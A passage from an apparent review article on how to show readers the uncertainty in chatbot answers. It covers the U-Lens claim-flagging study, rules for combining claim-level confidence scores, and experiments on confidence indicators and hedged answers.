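That score of 0.77 corresponds to roughly a 44% chance of error, not 77%. The raw score overstates the chance because the training gave supported and unsupported targets equal total weight, while only 19% of the targets in the test answers were unsupported. Mei and colleagues use the scores only for ranking, which avoids the problem.

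On the test answers, U-Lens had an AUROC of 0.726 overall, 0.717 for words and phrases, 0.754 for passages and 0.650 for sentences. This is close to what claim-by-claim sampling achieved on biographies in the February 2026 comparison of methods, though the models and texts were different. Unlike sampling, U-Lens does not require generating further answers.

Relations are scored separately, using the confidence of the language model that found them. Mei and colleagues report no test of this score's accuracy. The ranked list therefore mixes two kinds of scores that may not be comparable.

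The score also does not account for how much an error would matter. Suppose a birthplace has a 60% chance of being wrong and a drug dose has a 15% chance. If a wrong dose would do ten times as much harm, the reader should check the dose first, but U-Lens would rank the birthplace higher. Huang and colleagues considered importance when they chose claims for their experts, and the people in the formative study did so informally when they let minor doubts stand.

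### A reason for the doubt and a next step

The ranked list appears beside the answer. Selecting a target opens a card that briefly explains what might be wrong, describes what evidence would help settle it, and suggests an action, such as a web search or a follow-up question. Readers can hide targets below a chosen score, ask for more or less detail, and state how well they know the subject.

The reason on the card is a guess, because token probabilities can show that the model was uncertain about a place name but not that it confused two places. Still, a guess can give the reader something specific to look up. One participant gave the example of a card that gave a possibly confused location as the reason, which was enough to make the sentence worth checking. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) cites work in which people judged explanations of a model's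 uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a number, but people who find an explanation helpful don't necessarily make better decisions.

In the data-extraction experiment by Irons and colleagues, explanations made people miss more errors, but those explanations mostly defended the AI's answer, while the U-Lens cards give reasons to doubt it. Irons and colleagues relate their result to earlier research on automation, in which tools that gather information tend to help people, while tools that recommend a decision make them less likely to notice errors. U-Lens falls between these, because it recommends what to check and how but leaves the verdict to the reader. Participants in its evaluation did not simply follow instructions, since they chose the main recommended action in 43 of 90 checks.

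### Five checks per answer

For the evaluation, 18 people aged 18 to 26 imagined they were preparing background material for a group assignment. Each corrected two answers by Qwen3-8B before passing them to a teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer and, for the other, a simpler interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The labels came from the same logistic model. The order of the interfaces and the pairing of interfaces with answers varied between participants.

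Participants had exactly five checks per answer. For each check, they could open a Wikipedia page on the subject, ask another model, ask Qwen3-8B again, rely on their own knowledge or defer judgement. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Average per person | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on targets without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13* |
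| Checks that ended in a correct judgement | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3* |
| Minutes from choosing an action to saving a judgement | 3.5 | 2.7* |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59* |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94* |
| Effort (1–7) | 5.06 | 3.94* |
| Frustration (1–7) | 3.83 | 2.61* |

With U-Lens, about 97% of participants' checks went to a target that contained an error, compared with 65% with labels. The number of targets they looked at before choosing did not differ significantly. Several participants said that U-Lens saved them the work of deciding where to start.

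Mei and colleagues do not report how many of these errors people recognised, but the averages give a range. With U-Lens, people made about 3.6 correct judgements each, nearly all of them about real errors. With labels, they made about 3.1, of which up to 1.75 could have been about targets without an error. U-Lens therefore helped each person recognise between 0.4 and 2.2 more errors. If people with labels judged true and false targets equally well, the gain is about 1.5 errors per person, and the rate is 0.7 recognised errors per check with U-Lens compared with 0.4 with labels.

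The 97% hit rate is also surprising. The training answers contained about 47 targets each. If an ordinary answer has as many and a fifth of them are false, a score with an AUROC of 0.726 should put errors in only about half of the top five places. Even if 40% were false, the figure would be about three quarters. Both are rough estimates that assume bell-shaped scores. The relation targets may have been unusually accurate, or participants may have used their own knowledge to skip false alarms. The researchers also chose answers that were neither nearly flawless nor mostly wrong. None of this clearly explains the 97%, so another set of answers would probably produce more wasted checks.

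A smaller puzzle is that the averages for wasted checks and correct judgements are possible with 16 people but not with 18, and the paper doesn't mention leaving anyone out. Two missing people are unlikely to reverse such a large difference in wasted checks, but they could affect the results that were only just significant.

### What made the difference

The two interfaces differed in several ways. U-Lens ranked its targets, marked smaller pieces of text, explained each doubt and suggested an action. The support labels had none of these features and relied on the logistic model's sentence scores, which were its least accurate. Some of U-Lens's advantage may therefore come from better marks rather than from ranking or explanation. Testing a version with the same targets and ranking but no cards would show how much the explanations add.

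Both interfaces also marked the text, so the study can show that ranked, explained flags work better than bare labels, but not that they work better than plain text. Participants complained that the labels marked too many sentences, so people reading an unmarked answer might have done better than those with labels, and perhaps as well as those with U-Lens.

All the answers came from a model with 8 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading chatbots and more prone to error. If only 2% of targets were false and the score worked equally well, by the same rough calculation about one in 16 top-ranked targets would be false. That is still about three times the rate from picking targets at random, but most readers would make all five checks without finding an error. They might then stop using the list, and a single session with error-filled answers can't show whether that would happen.

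Because participants had to make five checks, the study also doesn't show how U-Lens affects how much people choose to check. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people searched less when they saw marks on reasoning steps. U-Lens might also lead people to check less when they can stop whenever they like, or it might encourage them to check more by making each check quicker.

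### Errors that are not on the list

Thirteen of the 18 participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. For people who otherwise check only what looks suspicious, a ranking is most useful on details like these. But some participants also paid less attention to the rest of the answer. One admitted not reading the unmarked content very carefully. Another said of a factual error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

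Six people worried that focusing on the listed targets broke up their reading and made it harder to understand the whole answer. One instead spent extra time, when not in a hurry, looking for problems the system had not listed.

These remarks suggest that people trusted unmarked claims too much, but the study did not measure this. Mei and colleagues do not report how many errors were missing from the list or whether people found any of them. Ignoring unmarked text may also have been the best strategy, since people had only five checks and the listed claims were much more likely to be false.

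People don't always treat such a list as complete. In the study by Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, the AI found 88 of the claims that participants highlighted, and the participants added 73 themselves. But the researchers had told them to look for claims worth checking, and they had no fixed number of checks. Someone with only five minutes to read a chatbot's answer has less reason to look beyond the list.

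## Judging the answer as a whole: the 5,151-person experiment

After dealing with the flags, a reader still has to decide whether to rely on the answer as a whole. Small chances of error in the unmarked claims add up. In the 20-claim example, each of the 15 unmarked claims had a 1-in-15 chance of being false, so a reader could be about 93% confident in any one of them. But if errors occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 15 is false is 1 − (14/15)^15, or about 64%.

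### When errors come together

Errors in one answer are often not independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, as InstructGPT did in many of the biographies that Cheng and colleagues checked, it gets many details wrong. Suppose this happens in a tenth of a model's biographies and makes half the claims in those biographies false. If 1 in 15 claims is false overall, fewer than 2% of the claims in the other biographies are false. The chance that all 15 claims in a biography are true is then about 68%, instead of the 36% it would be if errors were independent.

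Clustering also means that finding one false claim makes the others more likely to be false, which wouldn't happen if errors were independent. In the biography example, finding a false claim raises the chance that the model has the wrong person from 10% to 75%, and the chance that any other claim is false from under 7% to about 38%. A reader who confirms one error may therefore have good reason to discard the whole answer.

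When nobody knows how the errors are related, the claim scores only set limits. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, give the standard ones:

> highest possible chance that all claims are true = the lowest chance for any single claim
>
> lowest possible chance = 1 − (the sum of each claim's chance of being false), or 0 if this is negative

The chance that all 15 unmarked claims are true can be anywhere from 0% to 93%. It is 93% if the claims are always either all true or all false, and 0% if exactly one is always false, as in the original example.

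Figures for real chatbots also suggest that errors within an answer are not independent. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models from 2024 and 2025, shows that 12.7% of o3's claims and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's were false. o3's answers averaged about nine claims and gpt-5-thinking's about eight. If errors were independent, roughly 70% of o3's answers and 29% of gpt-5-thinking's would contain a false claim. In the chart, 22.0% and 4.8% contained a major false claim. Errors may have clustered in a few answers, or most may have been minor, and the chart doesn't show which.

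### Averages, minimums and products

A program that scores claims can combine the scores into one number for the whole answer. The three simplest rules are to average the scores, take the lowest, or multiply them. The table shows the result of each rule for three invented answers, assuming the scores are accurate probabilities.

| Invented answer | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 claims, each 93% likely to be true | 93% | 93% | 36% |
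| 15 claims, 14 at 99% and one at 14% | 93% | 14% | 12% |
| 3 claims, each 93% likely to be true | 93% | 93% | 81% |

The average estimates the share of claims that are true, whether or not errors cluster. It can be the same for an answer with one very doubtful claim and an answer with slight doubts throughout. The minimum reflects the very doubtful claim but doesn't account for the length of the answer. The product estimates the chance that every claim is true, but only if errors are independent.

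The best rule depends on what the number has to predict. Averaging worked best for Bouchard and colleagues, but their target was the share of true claims in each answer, which favours an average. They note that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

King and colleagues instead assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task. They used a language model to split "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims that all had to hold, scored each one and compared ways of combining the scores. On 192 office-software tasks, the average gap between the combined score and the actual success rate was 0.51 when they averaged the claim scores, 0.28 when they took the lowest and 0.13 when they multiplied them. On 187 programming tasks, the gaps were 0.25, 0.20 and 0.11. Multiplying gave the smallest gaps but was slightly worse than averaging at ranking successes above failures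 (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.71 on the office tasks, and 0.55 against 0.57 on the programming tasks).

One inaccurate score can also make the product far too low. In one of their cases, an agent entered a value that the system rejected, then corrected it and finished the job. The scoring program missed the correction and gave one claim a score of 0.10, which reduced the combined score to 0.08. Small errors in the scores also compound. Fifteen claims scored at 95% multiply to 46%, but if each is only 85% likely to be true, the correct figure is 9%.

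A combined score can look right when the claim scores are wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a wrong answer with ten steps, each with a confidence of 80%. The product is 11%, which is a sensible score for a wrong answer, but a reader looking at the steps would see high confidence in every one. Training a model on the lowest step score instead of the product encourages it to give the low score to the weakest step, which is more useful for placing flags.

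The choice of rule affects what a product does with an answer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses claim scores to accept an answer, reject it, look for more evidence or pass it to a person. It combines the scores by averaging them or by taking the minimum. If the system accepted anything above 80%, it would accept the second answer in the table when averaging but not when taking the minimum.

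### When the false claim is the one that matters

All three rules treat claims as equally important. If someone asks how many planets there are, an answer that says "nine" and then describes Venus and Mars correctly is mostly true but gets the question wrong.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much such an error changes an average score. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers and then falsify the most important fact in each. One altered answer made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. On questions with a single right answer, the change lowered the average share of supported claims only from 82.6% to 76.6%. The share of answers with at least one false claim that GPT-4o rated as vital rose from 45% to 90%. Deleting the key fact instead did not lower the average share of supported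 claims.

A warning based on this measure would be a problem because it would appear on 45% of unaltered answers. Importance is also hard to define for open-ended requests. In biographies and similar texts, GPT-4o labeled 11 of the 29 claims in an average answer as vital, compared with 4 of 22 for questions with a single answer. Wanner and colleagues say that errors in vital information damage trust more than errors in minor details, which is plausible, but they did not test this on readers.

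The error that makes an answer wrong can also lie outside the marked text. Nguyen and colleagues, whose highlights made people accept more wrong answers, had a second model rate its confidence in each highlighted fact. It gave high ratings to 79.2% of the highlights in right answers and 73.0% of those in wrong answers. Low ratings were more informative, at 6.0% of highlights in right answers and 13.8% in wrong ones. But a reader who mostly saw high ratings would learn very little about whether the conclusion was right.

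### What "85%" means to readers

Some designs put one indicator on the whole answer instead of flagging individual claims. Warren and colleagues studied these indicators in three stages during 2025: 8 interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151.

In the interviews, people aged 16 to 29 looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. In one version, a high-confidence answer was marked 85% and a low-confidence one 30%. Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what a percentage or a high rating meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. These interpretations differ greatly when applied to a 20-claim answer.

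| What a reader takes "85% confidence" to mean | What would follow for a 20-claim answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | An 85% chance that it contains no error |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | About three false claims |
| The share that comes from the cited source | 17 claims match a source that may itself be wrong |
| The system has already checked the answer | No need to check anything |

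If errors are independent, a 20-claim answer has an 85% chance of containing no errors when each claim is about 99% likely to be true, but only a 4% chance when each claim is 85% likely to be true. A product that shows a percentage without saying whether it applies to the whole answer or to each claim therefore leaves readers to guess between very different levels of risk.

Participants also wanted to use the chatbot's confidence to decide how much to check, which is harder with a single number for the whole answer. One suggested that the chatbot highlight or bold the parts it was less confident in, essentially a claim-level flag, and add the request "bolded parts, please fact-check".

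The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers and only 14 said they always did, but the rest include people who rarely check. Looking things up online and opening the chatbot's sources were among the most common ways to check. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common, although 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games.

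### The experiment

Each of the 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates when pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared in one of six versions:

- no indicator
- a small label giving high or low confidence
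- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree"

In the last version, the low-confidence sentence advised readers to double-check. After at least 30 seconds, participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked again about trust and their overall impression.

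In the table, d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of ratings. Each percentage is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, after excluding the variation due to the other factors.

| | Before people learned the truth | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: right compared with wrong answers | d = 0.08 | d = 1.94 |
| Overall impression: right compared with wrong answers | d = 0.12 | d = 2.40 |
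| Variation in trust due to correctness | 0.2% | 48.5% |
| Variation in trust due to the type of indicator | 0.3% | Not significant |
| Variation in overall impression due to the type of indicator | 0.4% | Not significant |

Before learning the truth, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference in trust was d = 0.08, which means that a person shown a right answer would report more trust than a person shown a wrong one about 52% of the time. After people learned the truth, the figure was about 91%.

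The type of indicator made little difference. Trust was slightly higher with labels and source icons than with percentages (d = 0.13 and 0.16), even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. No indicator changed trust significantly compared with having none.

The level of confidence shown mattered a little more. Among people who saw some expression of confidence, answers shown with high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those shown with low confidence got 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence level changed people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. The effect of the confidence level did not depend significantly on whether the answer was right, so a high-confidence label seems to mislead people about a wrong answer about as much as it helps them judge a right one.

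The indicators' effects disappeared once people knew the truth. This doesn't count against the indicators, because someone who already knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need a sign that it might be. Outside an experiment, readers usually have to judge an answer before anyone tells them whether it is right.

Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, with right and wrong answers combined. Warren and colleagues argue that confident errors are especially damaging and that cautious indicators may be safer. The interviews support this more strongly than the experiment does. In the experiment, participants probably trusted high-confidence answers more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall, and the extra loss of trust after a confident error accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation.

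Ratings on the five-point accuracy scale can't show whether a reader thinks an answer is partly wrong or is just unsure about it, a weakness that also matters for flagged text. The wrong snake-plant answer gave the right temperature but told people to water the plant every day and put it in direct sunlight. A reader who spotted both errors could reasonably choose 2, since one of the three instructions was correct, while a reader with no idea might choose 3.

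### Medical answers

People trusted the medical answer less than the gardening answer (d = 0.25) or the physics answer (d = 0.15). This was true whichever indicator they saw, and some of the gap remained after they learned whether the answer was correct. People who saw an expression of confidence rated the medical answer's accuracy at 3.60 on average, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics.

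This scepticism did not make people noticeably better at spotting the error, although the error was serious. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and a maximum of 2,400 mg a day, while the wrong one gave 500 mg and 7,400 mg. Few people know the right dose, and both answers ended by advising readers to consult a health professional.

The published analyses don't support Warren and colleagues' further claim that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical topics. The effect of high or low confidence on accuracy ratings, and on changes in trust and overall impression, did not differ significantly between topics. Each topic had only one question, so even the general scepticism might be partly a reaction to labetalol rather than to medicine.

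### "I'm not sure, but..."

An earlier experiment, which measured decisions, found larger effects from doubt expressed in the answer's wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, of the kind that Villavicencio and colleagues later used. One group had no assistant, and the others saw answers from a fictional search assistant that was wrong on half of the questions. In two of the groups with the assistant, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group whose assistant expressed no doubt.

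| | No doubt | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the assistant | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the assistant's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |

When the assistant expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by about nine percentage points, but people with no assistant did at least as well. An assistant that is wrong half the time is worse than a web search, and expressing doubt only offset the harm the assistant did.

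The researchers attached hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong. It worked by making people more cautious. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered readers' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the assistant was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong. By these figures, random first-person hedges help only if the assistant is right less than about 74% of the time. For hedges in general terms, the limit is about 57%. Current chatbots are right more often than that on most questions, so a product would have to attach hedges mainly to wrong answers for them to help.

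The experiment also provides a rough test of whether hedging some answers makes readers trust the others more. When the assistant was wrong, 33.0% of judgements were correct among people who never saw a hedge. Among people who saw hedges on some answers, the figure for unhedged wrong answers was 43.6% in the first-person group and 32.8% in the other group. So there is no sign that unhedged answers gained trust, and first-person hedges may have made people warier of them. These estimates come from separate statistical models and have wide margins of error, and readers may treat separate answers differently from claims within one answer.

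### The missing measurement

No study seems to have asked readers of claim-flagged text to estimate how much of the answer is true. The closest measures are the overall ratings that Villavicencio and colleagues, Li and Aral, and Law and colleagues collected. Researchers can compare a rating of 3.6 out of 5 with another group's rating, but not with the share of claims that are true, such as 16 out of 20.

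People can at least detect different amounts of error when an answer has no flags. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each rated the accuracy of nine answers: three genuine, three slightly false and three very false. Average ratings fell as the answers became more false. People who saw search results beside the answers rated the false ones lower than people without search results did. Those who ran the search themselves also rated the genuine answers higher, which suggests better judgement rather than suspicion of every answer.

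The same design could test flags if it asked for numbers. Readers would see an answer with a known number of false claims, either plain or with flags, and then answer three questions:

- How many of the 20 claims are false?
- How many of the unmarked claims are false?
- How likely is it that the answer gets the main point right?

In the 20-claim example, the correct replies to the first two questions are four and one. A reader who replied zero to the second question would be trusting the unmarked claims too much, and a reader who replied five would be trusting them too little.

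The study would also need answers with different error rates. A reader who counted the flags in the 20-claim example would conclude that five claims were false, which is close to the truth only because the method's false alarms roughly cancel out its misses. If one claim in 20 were false, the same method would flag about three on average, so this reader would think the answer had about three times as many false claims as it did. The study could also move one false claim from a minor detail to the main point, without changing the number of flags, to test whether readers judge an answer by what is wrong with it or by how much of it is flagged.
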